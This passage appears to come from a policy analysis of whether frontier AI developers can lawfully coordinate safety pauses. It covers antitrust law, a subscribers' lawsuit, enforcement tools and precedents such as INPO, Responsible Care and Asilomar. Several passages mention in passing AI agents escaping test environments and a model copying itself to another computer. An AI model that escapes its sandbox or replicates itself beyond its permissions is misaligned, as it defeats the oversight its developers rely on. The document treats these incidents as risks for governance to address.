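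AI developers might also lose under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger public safety. The Supreme Court called this a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition gives better results, and courts are reluctant to consider arguments that a particular industry is too dangerous for competition. Felstead acknowledges that a court might be more lenient with AI developers, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who are not their customers.

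Both precedents leave developers some room to agree on shared rules. In the football case, the Court struck down the television plan but applied the rule of reason, because teams can't offer a league without agreeing on some limits. The engineers had banned bidding on every project, simple or complicated, and a pause that began only when a model failed a test would be much narrower.

### Testing, sharing information and pausing

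Joint safety testing carries the least antitrust risk because it doesn't limit what any company sells. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models that were already public. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests they may have done so for fear of regulators. If so, legal doubt has already made joint testing less useful, because a company's most dangerous model may be one it has not released.

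The legal risk of sharing information depends on what is shared. An alert that agents have found a way out of a common type of test environment helps rivals fix a fault, but a schedule of future training runs and releases would show them how hard they need to compete. Singh notes in ProMarket, a competition policy site at the University of Chicago, that the Justice Department thinks exchanging information can break the law by itself, even if it doesn't lead to explicit price fixing.

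Singh's example is Anthropic's Glasswing project, which gave more than 40 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Apple, exclusive access to Mythos Preview so that they could find and repair flaws. Google could make its browser safe while smaller rivals waited, and the security firm CrowdStrike had the same advantage over its competitors. Singh warns that a court could see the arrangement as a concerted refusal to deal, in which companies jointly shut others out. Such a refusal can be illegal per se. Even a defensive project can therefore raise antitrust questions if its members gain an advantage that outsiders can't get.

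A joint pause carries the most legal risk, though Felstead shows that the risk depends heavily on which version of Alaga and Schuett's scheme developers adopt. If each developer decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk. A formal agreement to pause could be illegal per se. Separate contracts between each developer and a single auditor would be easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's product, so the contracts would work much like an agreement among the companies.

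The features that make a pause effective also make it look illegal. In models of competition, companies keep a rule if their rivals can quickly discover a breach and respond. But commitments, notifications, checks and consequences for defection also help to prove that the companies had an agreement, and a prosecutor could fairly describe such an arrangement as a cartel policing its members.

The 2026 proposals carry quite different risks under competition law. Anthropic's 14-day wait should be safe because the company adopted it alone. The audits in the White House accord don't limit what anyone sells. A shared limit on perplexity is much more exposed, because companies would be agreeing on how good their products may become. A rule that let developers exceed a threshold once they had demonstrated their safeguards would look more like a safety standard.

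Courts are fairly tolerant of safety standards. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court said that private standards can benefit competition if they rest on objective expert opinion and the procedure prevents interested companies from biasing them. In that case, makers of steel conduit for electrical wiring had biased the process by packing a standards meeting with new members to vote against plastic conduit. A body run only by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would have trouble showing that its procedures were unbiased.

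Evan Miller of the law firm V&E is more optimistic than Felstead. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, he says companies have more room for collective safety work than the debate suggests, because several existing routes offer some protection and oversight. The two may disagree less than it seems, since Felstead accepts that some safety cooperation could survive a legal challenge. But he expects company lawyers to advise against it because it would risk years of litigation and possible treble damages. State attorneys general could also sue after federal officials had decided not to.

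### European competition law

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements whose object or effect is to restrict competition. Its examples include agreements to limit "technical development", a phrase that closely fits a joint slowdown. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, and customers can sue for their losses in national courts.

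There is an exception for agreements that meet four conditions. The agreement must improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress. Consumers must get a fair share of the benefit, every restriction must be necessary, and substantial competition must remain. In principle any agreement can qualify, so developers could at least defend theirs on safety grounds, which an American court might not allow.

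Two of the Commission's decisions suggest how that hearing might go. In 1999 it allowed washing machine makers to stop selling their least efficient models, partly because of the environmental benefits. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the cartel.

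A pause would resemble both cases, because it would hold back a technology to make it safer. Developers would have to prove that the gain in safety was real and that a less restrictive rule would not have achieved it. An agreement to delay only models that had failed a test would be easier to defend than a general limit on the speed of development.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they accuse the companies of illegally agreeing to slow down. They want to represent subscribers across the country, and are asking for treble damages and an order to end the alleged agreement.

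The plaintiffs suing over the AI slowdown pact allege that it is a cartel formed in public, though cartels normally hide. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs have no internal documents or confidential witnesses and rely on press reports and the executives' statements. They treat Amodei's essay of 12 September as an offer and the replies from Musk, Altman and Hassabis as acceptance. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

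The price of a subscription has not gone up, so the plaintiffs need another way to show a loss. They argue that subscribers also pay for continuing improvements, and that they get less for the same money if companies agree to improve their models more slowly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 million people pay $20 a month and that the agreement makes the service worth 10% less than it would have been. Subscribers would lose $2 a month each, or $240 million a year in total, and treble damages would be $720 million.

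Levine (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*, points out that the plaintiffs concede a timing problem. Models take months to develop, so an agreement made in September would not yet have affected the products on sale. But they argue that the agreement has already changed the companies' incentives. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released new models, which makes a slowdown harder to prove.

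It is also doubtful that the four executives agreed to anything definite. Altman's one specific commitment, to admit embedded evaluators, doesn't limit output, and none of the replies committed anyone to delaying a particular model. But courts can infer an agreement from conduct, and the plaintiffs say that a working group of company representatives has met regularly since July. The group's discussions could matter more than the executives' posts.

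Two other California cases are mixed news for the plaintiffs. In November, a judge in the same federal district refused to dismiss a suit accusing three memory-chip makers of conspiring to restrict supply, according to LitNews' *Judge Refuses to Dismiss DRAM Supply Conspiracy Suit Against Samsung, SK Hynix* (2026). Another federal judge threw out ChatGPT users' antitrust claim that Microsoft had undermined OpenAI by making it use only Microsoft's cloud, as Law360 reported in *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. The memory-chip case is the closer comparison because it also concerns an alleged agreement among rivals to limit supply, though the judge decided only that the allegations were plausible.

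The plaintiffs had served their complaint on all four companies by 3 October, and responses were due in mid-October. The first case conference is on 23 December, so a verdict is probably a long way off. The suit may affect the companies sooner, because anything their executives say in favour of pacing could become evidence.

### The argument over a waiver

Amodei anticipated the legal problem in his September essay, writing that the government did not have to join the companies' talks but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Two days later Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin its work. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

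The plaintiffs present Amodei's request as proof that he knew the conduct was risky, and Altman's unwillingness to wait as proof of intent. Neither argument is very convincing. A company that asks for permission may just be careful, and Altman was talking about giving people confidence in AI safety, which companies can do partly through testing and standards. Amodei and Altman could both be right, since joint testing is probably lawful already and a joint limit on speed may not be.

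The plaintiffs say they don't object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. American law protects such requests anyway, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1961 that rivals can lobby the government together without breaking the Sherman Act.

Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that some senators tried to add such an exemption to the annual defence bill. The companies approached both Congress and regulators about an exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the exemption they wanted as broad, whereas Amodei had publicly asked for a narrow waiver. The administration's phrase "moat-digging" refers to the charge that safety rules shield incumbents from competition.

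The idea of an antitrust exemption has little support elsewhere in Washington. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said "there is no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more regulation and an exemption at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and argue that safety talks can go ahead without an exemption.

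In November, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts about an agreement to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. It asked whether the law should treat this as ordinary safety cooperation or give it special protection (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *AI & Antitrust*, 2026). One of the two positions it offered was that no exemption is needed, because existing principles can already recognise genuine, narrowly tailored cooperation. It also raised the possibility of clearer guidance from regulators. Felstead, who thinks the law discourages useful safety work, wants such guidance but rejects a general exemption.

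### How cooperation could become lawful

A group of companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which gives the department's view of a specific plan. Singh notes that the department issued several during the COVID-19 pandemic, declining to challenge joint efforts to produce and distribute protective equipment and medicines. A letter about AI could limit what information companies share and how long an arrangement lasts. The federal government would then be unlikely to bring a case, though it still could, and subscribers could still sue.

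General guidance would help more companies at once. The Justice Department and the FTC had guidelines on cooperation among competitors from 2000, including "safety zones" for arrangements unlikely to harm competition. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, with Ferguson dissenting. They opened an inquiry into new guidance in February 2026 and were still working on it in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Felstead wants the agencies to explain when a pause would fall under the rule of reason. That would reassure company lawyers, but courts could still disagree with the agencies.

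Congress could change the law, for example by extending the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Courts judge joint research covered by the act under the rule of reason, and plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses. In the hypothetical subscription example, damages would fall from $720 million to $240 million. The act excludes agreements that restrict output, so Felstead suggests an exception for restrictions linked to a specific danger, under a public, temporary and reviewable process.

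Another model is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts the exchange of information about cyber threats from antitrust law. A similar act for AI would protect warnings about escaped agents, but companies would need a broader exemption to agree on a pause.

Felstead thinks the cleanest solution would be a legal duty to stop at specified thresholds, because companies that obey a statute are not conspiring. He also considers it the least likely solution in the near term. Unlike an exemption, which only lets willing companies cooperate, a duty would also bind unwilling ones.

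### What could bind developers

Several existing or proposed laws put some pressure on developers, and so do contracts and insurance policies.

| Means of enforcement | Who can act | For what | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026 | The state's attorney general | Failing to publish or follow a safety framework, making false statements about catastrophic risk, or not reporting a critical incident | Up to $1 million per violation |
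| SB 813, a California bill, as introduced in 2025 | Nobody directly | Lacking a certificate from a private body approved by the state | No special defence if somebody sues |
| EU AI Act, with powers over general-purpose models since August 2026 | European Commission | Failing to assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents or provide access to a model | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; limits on sales |
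| Contract among developers | The other parties | Breaking the agreed rule | Damages or a court order |
| Liability | Injured people and companies | Harm caused by carelessness or a defective product | Compensation |
| Insurance | The insurer | Breaking the terms of the policy | Loss of cover or a higher premium |

California's SB 53 doesn't contain a shared rule, but it could help enforce one. If each developer wrote the same limit into its safety framework, the state could penalise any that broke it. But a company can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The penalty is also small for a large developer. It is at most $1 million per violation, and OpenAI's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was about $1 million every 20 minutes.

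California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. This allegation goes further than SB 53, which requires companies to disclose their safeguards and follow their own frameworks but sets no minimum safety standard. If the state wins, courts could judge whether developers' precautions were good enough after something has gone wrong.

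SB 813 would instead reward companies for submitting to inspection. In the version introduced in 2025, a developer with a certified model would have a defence against claims for personal injury or property damage. That defence is worth little to a company that doesn't expect to be sued, and a lax certifier could protect careless developers.

The EU's fines are large enough to deter some violations. At its second-quarter rate, OpenAI's revenue would be about $27 billion a year, and 3% of that is about $800 million. Suppose a company could gain $500 million (an invented figure) by breaking a rule. An $800 million fine would deter it if the chance of getting caught was above about 62%, while California's $1 million fine would not deter it even if it was certain to be caught.

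The Commission has not yet fined a frontier developer under the AI Act, but Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission may open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. According to The Next Web, some lawyers argue that the act's research exemption covers the tests from which the companies' agents escaped. If they are right, the Commission would have little power over rushed work inside laboratories, where much of the danger from automated research would arise.

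The United States still has no federal equivalent. Opponents blocked a federal AI bill on 29 September, the day Trump and the company leaders signed the White House accord, so nobody can sue or impose fines under it.

Developers could instead sign a binding contract, but none has signed one that limits the speed of development. Courts generally refuse to enforce agreements that violate antitrust law, so a company that wanted to leave a pause could argue that the pause had been illegal from the start. Even under a lawful contract, it would be hard to calculate how much a company lost because a rival trained a model too early. The companies could agree on the damages in advance, but American courts reject sums that look like punishments.

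People have begun to use liability law against AI companies. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. Since January 2026, a California law has barred developers from arguing in their defense that an AI system caused harm autonomously, which could matter in cases about runaway agents. A European directive extending strict liability for defective products to software applies from 9 December 2026. People who suffer injury or property damage will not have to prove that the maker was careless, but they will have to show that the product was defective and caused the harm.

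Liability makes a company bear more of the harm it causes. In the simple game with two companies, the defector lost only 20 points in a disaster, so it would accept an added risk of up to 5%. If courts could make it pay another 80, it would accept only 1%, which is still far above the 0.05% that the world's loss would justify. A company can't pay more than it owns, so liability deters moderate accidents better than catastrophes.

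An insurer has its own money at stake, so it has a reason to inspect a developer and charge more for bad practice. The nuclear industry's mutual insurance is a model for this. But insurers may prefer not to cover AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from their policies. Neither SB 53 nor the EU AI Act requires developers to buy insurance, so a company that dislikes an insurer's conditions can go uninsured.

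### Whether rules need legal backing

Some rules without such backing can still be enforced. In the repeated game, companies comply without a court's involvement because a breach would end their rivals' cooperation. Public promises also carry some legal risk. The FTC and state attorneys general can sue companies that deceive consumers, and investors can sue over misleading statements about a business. Investor lawsuits become a more important risk as Anthropic prepares to sell shares to the public. A company that publicly promised to keep a limit and secretly broke it could be liable under laws that aren't specific to AI.

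These laws work best against false statements. A company that openly withdraws a promise, as Anthropic did with part of its pause commitment in February, has deceived nobody. A voluntary rule also cannot bind a company that refuses to join, or force a company to admit an inspector it doesn't want. Retaliation by rivals, which keeps companies following the rule in the models, could itself lead to an antitrust suit if the companies had agreed on it beforehand.

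Legal backing matters most when a developer that breaks the rules could gain a decisive lead, because retaliation would then come too late. But lawsuits can take years, and Christiano thinks fully automated research could produce superintelligence within six months. A fine imposed afterwards would achieve nothing, so an authority would need the power to enter a data centre and stop a training run within days. Amodei's five principles would give government-approved testers the power to block training, but Congress has not passed such a law.

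## What happened when other industries regulated themselves

Other industries, including nuclear power and chemicals, have tried to regulate themselves with little or no help from the law. Companies in both of these industries feared that one firm's disaster would ruin the rest, but the two industries built very different institutions in response.

### Nuclear power

A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. Within the year, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their own plants. They expected another accident to turn the public against all of them. It could also cost them all money, because the Price-Anderson Act requires every other operator to contribute if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers.

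INPO's teams include experienced operators on loan from other utilities. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that they review every American reactor about every two years. Between visits, INPO tracks events, equipment and power output, and companies can compare their plants with the rest of the industry, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026).

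James Ellis, a former head of INPO, says it works partly because of numerical grades, tough language and the involvement of chief executives. The reports are confidential, so a plant's managers can be frank without embarrassing the company in public. If a plant doesn't improve, INPO takes the matter as high as the company's board, and its pressure can lead to new leadership or a shutdown, according to a presentation at CSIS, a Washington think tank. A poor grade also affects the plant's insurance premium, and Devanney thinks a plant outside INPO could hardly get insurance.

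The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can close a plant, backs the industry's self-regulation through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* notes that INPO has twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC then ordered a shutdown.

The United States has not had a comparable accident since 1979. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) also cites 1998 research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that modelled INPO's effects and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, which means much of what INPO asks for pays for itself.

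It is hard to say how much of this record is due to INPO. Every utility with a nuclear plant joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with, and the NRC also tightened its own rules after the accident. The inspections didn't catch everything, either. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's lid.

The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Companies can evidently accept harsh inspection from a body they created themselves. Some members did challenge INPO during its first five years, according to the CSIS presentation, but INPO came out of the dispute with more authority.

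Formal procedures don't guarantee any of this. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research on how people in Japan's nuclear industry followed procedures before the 2011 Fukushima disaster while practising "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts.

### Chemicals

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Over the decade to 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. The Chemical Manufacturers Association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care and required its members to adopt it.

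The programme had ten principles and more than 100 management practices, but members set their own targets and graded their own progress. A company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association never expelled a member for falling short.

King and Lenox tested the programme in 2000, using the emissions that American factories must report to the government. Their data covered 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, of which 130 belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of rubbing alcohol. For each branch of the industry and each year, they then estimated how much a facility with *s* employees would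 normally emit:

predicted emissions = α + β₁*s* + β₂*s*².

A facility counted as dirty if it emitted more than expected for its size and branch of industry. King and Lenox found that the programme's members were dirtier than comparable firms to begin with, and then improved more slowly. After 1990, firms outside the programme improved faster than before, while members kept improving at the same pace.

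The finding that members improved more slowly is uncertain. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which could make their improvement look slower. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger criticise the study for using poor data on output and for basing the self-comparison on the few firms that joined or left. Even with a method meant to correct for differences between firms that join and firms that don't, they found that members' plants polluted no less than similar plants owned by non-members, and more by some estimates.

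The programme may have done much better on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. A second method gave an effect less than a quarter as large, though still worth $180 million a year. One likely reason for the difference between pollution and accidents is that an explosion damages the company's own plant, while legal emissions mostly harm other people. If so, an AI standards body might be fairly good at preventing break-ins that embarrass its members but bad at limiting risks to everyone else.

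From 2005, members needed certification from an independent body, but this did not clearly fix the programme. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants, and Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents. Both studies would understate the benefit of certification if members improved before the 2005 deadline. King is more hopeful in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, where he credits the industry with bringing in outside verification and discipline after his study and says that members became more likely to have management systems that reduce toxic waste.

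The programme does seem to have protected the industry's reputation. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that an accident at one firm harmed other chemical firms more after a major crisis, but that this harm shrank once the industry had begun to regulate itself. This is worrying alongside the pollution results, because a trade association can help its members by changing what people think of them. King and Lenox point out that an association may find this easier than changing what its members do.

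### How long agreements among rivals last

Cartels provide far more cases. A price-fixing cartel has a worse purpose than a safety agreement, but its members also agree to limit what they do even though each could gain by cheating, and they can't ask a court to enforce the agreement.

*What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006), a review of many earlier studies, finds that the average cartel lasts about five years. Many collapse within a year, while others last for decades. Cartels also often break up and form again.

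Levenstein and Suslow found that cartels fail more often because new competitors enter the market, or because members can't agree on new terms when conditions change, than because members cheat. Economists had long expected cheating to be the main cause. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2010), a later study of 81 international cartels, found that they lasted 8.1 years on average and that cheating was the main cause of failure in only six cases. Antitrust authorities ended almost 80% of them. The true average life is probably shorter, because the study covered only cartels that the authorities had caught, and very short ones tend to escape notice.

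The vitamin B6 cartel shows how fast outsiders can end an agreement. Chinese producers outside the cartel increased their share of the world market from 3% in 1991 to 48% in 1993, and the members soon abandoned the agreement. Chinese AI developers with open-weight models could likewise end a pacing agreement among American companies.

About a third of the 81 cartels had a scheme to compensate members who sold less than their agreed share, and those cartels were significantly less likely to break up. Cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to collapse. This may still be consistent with the repeated game, where the threat of retaliation keeps members following the rule, because an effective threat seldom has to be carried out and cartels that resort to punishment may already be failing. These findings suggest that AI developers could benefit from agreeing beforehand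 on what happens when a rule costs one company much more than the others.

Impatience matters too, as the theory predicts. Levenstein and Suslow found that cartel members close to bankruptcy were too impatient to keep colluding, though changes in market interest rates had no apparent effect. But *Price Fixing Hits Home*, which covers more than 500 American cartels prosecuted between 1961 and 2013, found that cartels broke up more often when real interest rates were high. OpenAI isn't near bankruptcy, but its heavy losses this year may make it hard to wait for a rule's long-term benefits.

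If a pacing agreement lasted as long as the average cartel, it would provide much more than the extra year or two Amodei hopes for, but it probably wouldn't last that long. A cartel makes its members richer from the start, whereas developers would give up revenue for a safety benefit they can't see. But governments try to break up cartels, and they might support a pacing agreement.

### The Asilomar pause

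Scientists have voluntarily paused dangerous research at least once. In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, then a new technique for joining genes from different organisms. The first kind gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The second put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria.

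The letter had no legal force and nobody inspected laboratories, but there are no known violations from the following seven months. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced the pause with graded safeguards. Riskier experiments needed more secure laboratories, and sometimes bacteria too weak to survive outside them. The most dangerous experiments remained off limits. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these ideas into guidelines for the laboratories it funded.

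Berg's request was easy to follow. He named particular experiments, so biologists could tell whether a project was covered, and he asked them to wait only until a meeting. The field was small, few of its members had a commercial reason to hurry, and most relied on public grants and their colleagues' good opinion.

In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, was racing others to clone the insulin gene and used a carrier molecule that the NIH had not yet certified. The breach was minor, but it came once finishing first had become valuable. The researchers destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier.

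Asilomar shows that competing researchers will stop specified work for some months if respected colleagues ask them to. It can't show that a voluntary pause prevents disasters, because later experience suggested that the risks were smaller than people had feared, and the NIH relaxed its guidelines over the following years as a result.

### Bank supervisors

Amodei cites bank examiners as a precedent for embedded evaluators, but they work for the government, so this isn't really self-regulation. American regulators keep permanent teams at the largest banks, where they read internal reports, question managers and can order changes.

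The relocation of one federal office in 1983 gives some idea of how much examiners matter. The office supervised savings and loan associations, and when it moved from Little Rock to Dallas, most of its supervisory staff did not go with it. Associations in its district then took more risks, and more of them failed than in comparable districts.

But examiners can work inside a bank and still miss serious problems. JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on derivatives in 2012, in the "London Whale" affair, although dozens of examiners worked on its premises. A Senate investigation found that the bank had withheld information from them and that they had overlooked warning signs. Supervisors had identified problems at Silicon Valley Bank, but 31 of their findings were still unresolved when depositors withdrew $42 billion in a single day in March 2023. The bank failed the next day.

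Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had legal powers but did not use them in time. AI evaluators whom a company lets in voluntarily would have no such powers. They could report that a training run looked dangerous, but someone else would have to stop it.

### Five conditions and how well AI meets them

Five conditions recur in the more successful cases: few members, harm to every member when one has an accident, real inspection, consequences for breaking the rules, and a government ready to step in. The cases are few and differ in many other ways, so this list is a rough, untested guide.

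| | Few members | Shared harm | Inspection | Cost of breaking the rules | Government threat | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Yes, 27 by the NRC's count | Yes, in reputation and money | Thorough, by peers | Insurance, pressure on the board, possible shutdown | Strong | No comparable accident since 1979 |
| Responsible Care | No, 130 to 160 firms studied | Yes, in reputation | Self-assessment at first | Almost none | Weak | Emissions no better than outsiders'; probably fewer accidents |
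| Cartels | Usually, 7.4 on average in the later study | Lost profits | Often good, through shared sales data | Compensation or a price war | Against the cartel | Five to eight years on average |
| Asilomar | A small field | Yes, in public trust | None during the pause | Colleagues' disapproval; grants from 1976 | Moderate | No known breach for seven months |
| Bank supervision | No | Yes, panic can spread | Permanent, at the largest banks | Orders and fines | The supervisor is the government | Less risk-taking, but serious misses |

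Few companies develop frontier AI at the moment, but it's unclear whether that will last. In the nuclear industry, newcomers are now testing a voluntary system. Nine companies are taking part in an American government programme to start up new kinds of reactor, and Camacho reports that only one belongs to INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. An adviser to one of the others said it was "too early" to commit fully. Oklo, a reactor company that Altman has backed, hopes to join. Newcomers haven't seen the benefits of membership and may regard inspections as red tape.

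An accident at one AI company harms the others less than the companies' statements suggest. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that an "AI Three Mile Island" would damage the whole industry's reputation. That may be true of a disaster, but the Hugging Face break-in had no such effect, and demand for OpenAI's next model exceeded what the company could supply. Chemical firms suffered more from one another's accidents only after a major crisis, and AI has not had one comparable to Bhopal. Developers may therefore lack this reason to cooperate until after the kind of accident that cooperation is meant to prevent.

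AI developers would also find it harder to inspect each other. American utilities mostly serve separate regions, so one can lend its engineers to another without giving away anything valuable. An engineer from Anthropic who inspected OpenAI would learn how to compete with it. Outside evaluators avoid this problem, but they lack the equivalent of INPO's decades of data on well-run plants. The White House accord in particular risks the same problems as the certification of chemical companies, because it also relies on audits without an agreed standard.

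At present, a developer could leave an AI standards body with few consequences. No insurer would drop it, and its customers might not notice. Trout would change this by requiring developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a mutual insurer that they own together. Each company would then pay for the others' carelessness, much as nuclear operators do.

The largest difference between AI and nuclear power is in the threat of government action. King and Lenox attribute the success of INPO, the nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, partly to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which the political scientist Joseph Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". They suggest that self-regulation may need sanctions from "informed outsiders". After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, Bill Reilly, who co-chaired the presidential inquiry, considered an equivalent of INPO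 for offshore drilling, but only in addition to strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal (2010). Without government oversight, the standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning would be more like the chemical industry's Responsible Care program in its early years than like INPO. The European Commission has some of the powers it would need to act as the NRC does, but no American agency can order a developer to stop training.

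### Speed and the prize for being first

Even an AI body that met all five conditions would have less time than its predecessors. INPO took five years to establish its authority, and Responsible Care took 16 years to make outside certification compulsory. Under Christiano's forecast, an AI body would have about six months once AI research is fully automated. Mengesha adds that nuclear and public health institutions built trust over decades and learned from accidents, which is too slow or too dangerous for AI. Those institutions also had clearer definitions of an emergency. A meltdown is easy to recognise, but people may disagree about whether a model that copied itself to another computer and then did nothing has caused an emergency.

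An AI developer that breaks shared rules might also gain a decisive lead, and none of the five cases offered a comparable reward. A utility that neglected safety might save some money, but it could not take over the country's electricity supply, and King and Lenox note that regulation had reduced competition among utilities.

Of these efforts, only Asilomar moved fast enough. Developers could copy its method by naming a few kinds of training or research to postpone until a fixed date, when they would meet to agree on safeguards. The biologists, though, had little to lose by waiting seven months.

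## Whether shared rules could make outcomes worse

AI developers have more to lose by waiting than the biologists did, because rivals who never agreed to wait could overtake them. A rule that slows only the most careful companies may increase the risk, because a less careful company could then be the first to build dangerously capable AI.

### Rivals who keep going

David Sacks relies heavily on this argument. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) quotes his warning that a regulator would make AI models wait for approval and handicap the United States against China, "which will not adopt the same constraints". Amodei accepts the basic point. In a passage that Berkowitz quotes, he writes that pacing in democracies "will be limited by the lead" American companies have over authoritarian countries, chiefly China. If they slowed down by more than that lead,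 he expects Chinese projects to pull ahead and create a serious national security risk.

The best evidence on the size of the lead comes from open-weight models, many of them Chinese, because anyone can test them. The research group Epoch AI found that since January the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed models, which people can use only through their developers, on its capability index. In October it estimated that they were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, 2026).

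The true lead may be longer. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months when the questions were public, but by eight to ten months when they were secret. One likely reason is that developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident. None of these estimates includes the stronger models that the leading companies have not released.

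But followers now catch up faster. SemiAnalysis reports that open models did not match GPT-3.5 Turbo until July 2024, about 16 months after its release. DeepSeek V3 matched GPT-4o that December, seven months after GPT-4o's release.

A model can also be dangerous while it is still behind the leading models. In an October test described in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the Chinese open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000 each. It worked from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users.

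### What a lead of four to seven months buys

Suppose that the followers keep their present speed. If the leaders stop completely, a four-month lead lasts four months. If they go at half speed, the followers gain half a month every month, so the lead lasts eight months. In general, a lead of *L* months lasts

*L*/(1 − *r*) months

if the leaders move at a fraction *r* of their normal speed. By the end they are always *L* months behind their original schedule.

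| Leaders' speed | How long a 4-month lead lasts | How long a 7-month lead lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 4 months | 7 months |
| Half of normal | 8 months | 14 months |
| Three-quarters of normal | 16 months | 28 months |
| Total delay in every case | 4 months | 7 months |

So a gentler slowdown lasts longer but doesn't add any more delay. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, and the American lead alone can't provide that. He also writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time without sacrificing that lead, but that requires the followers to slow down too.

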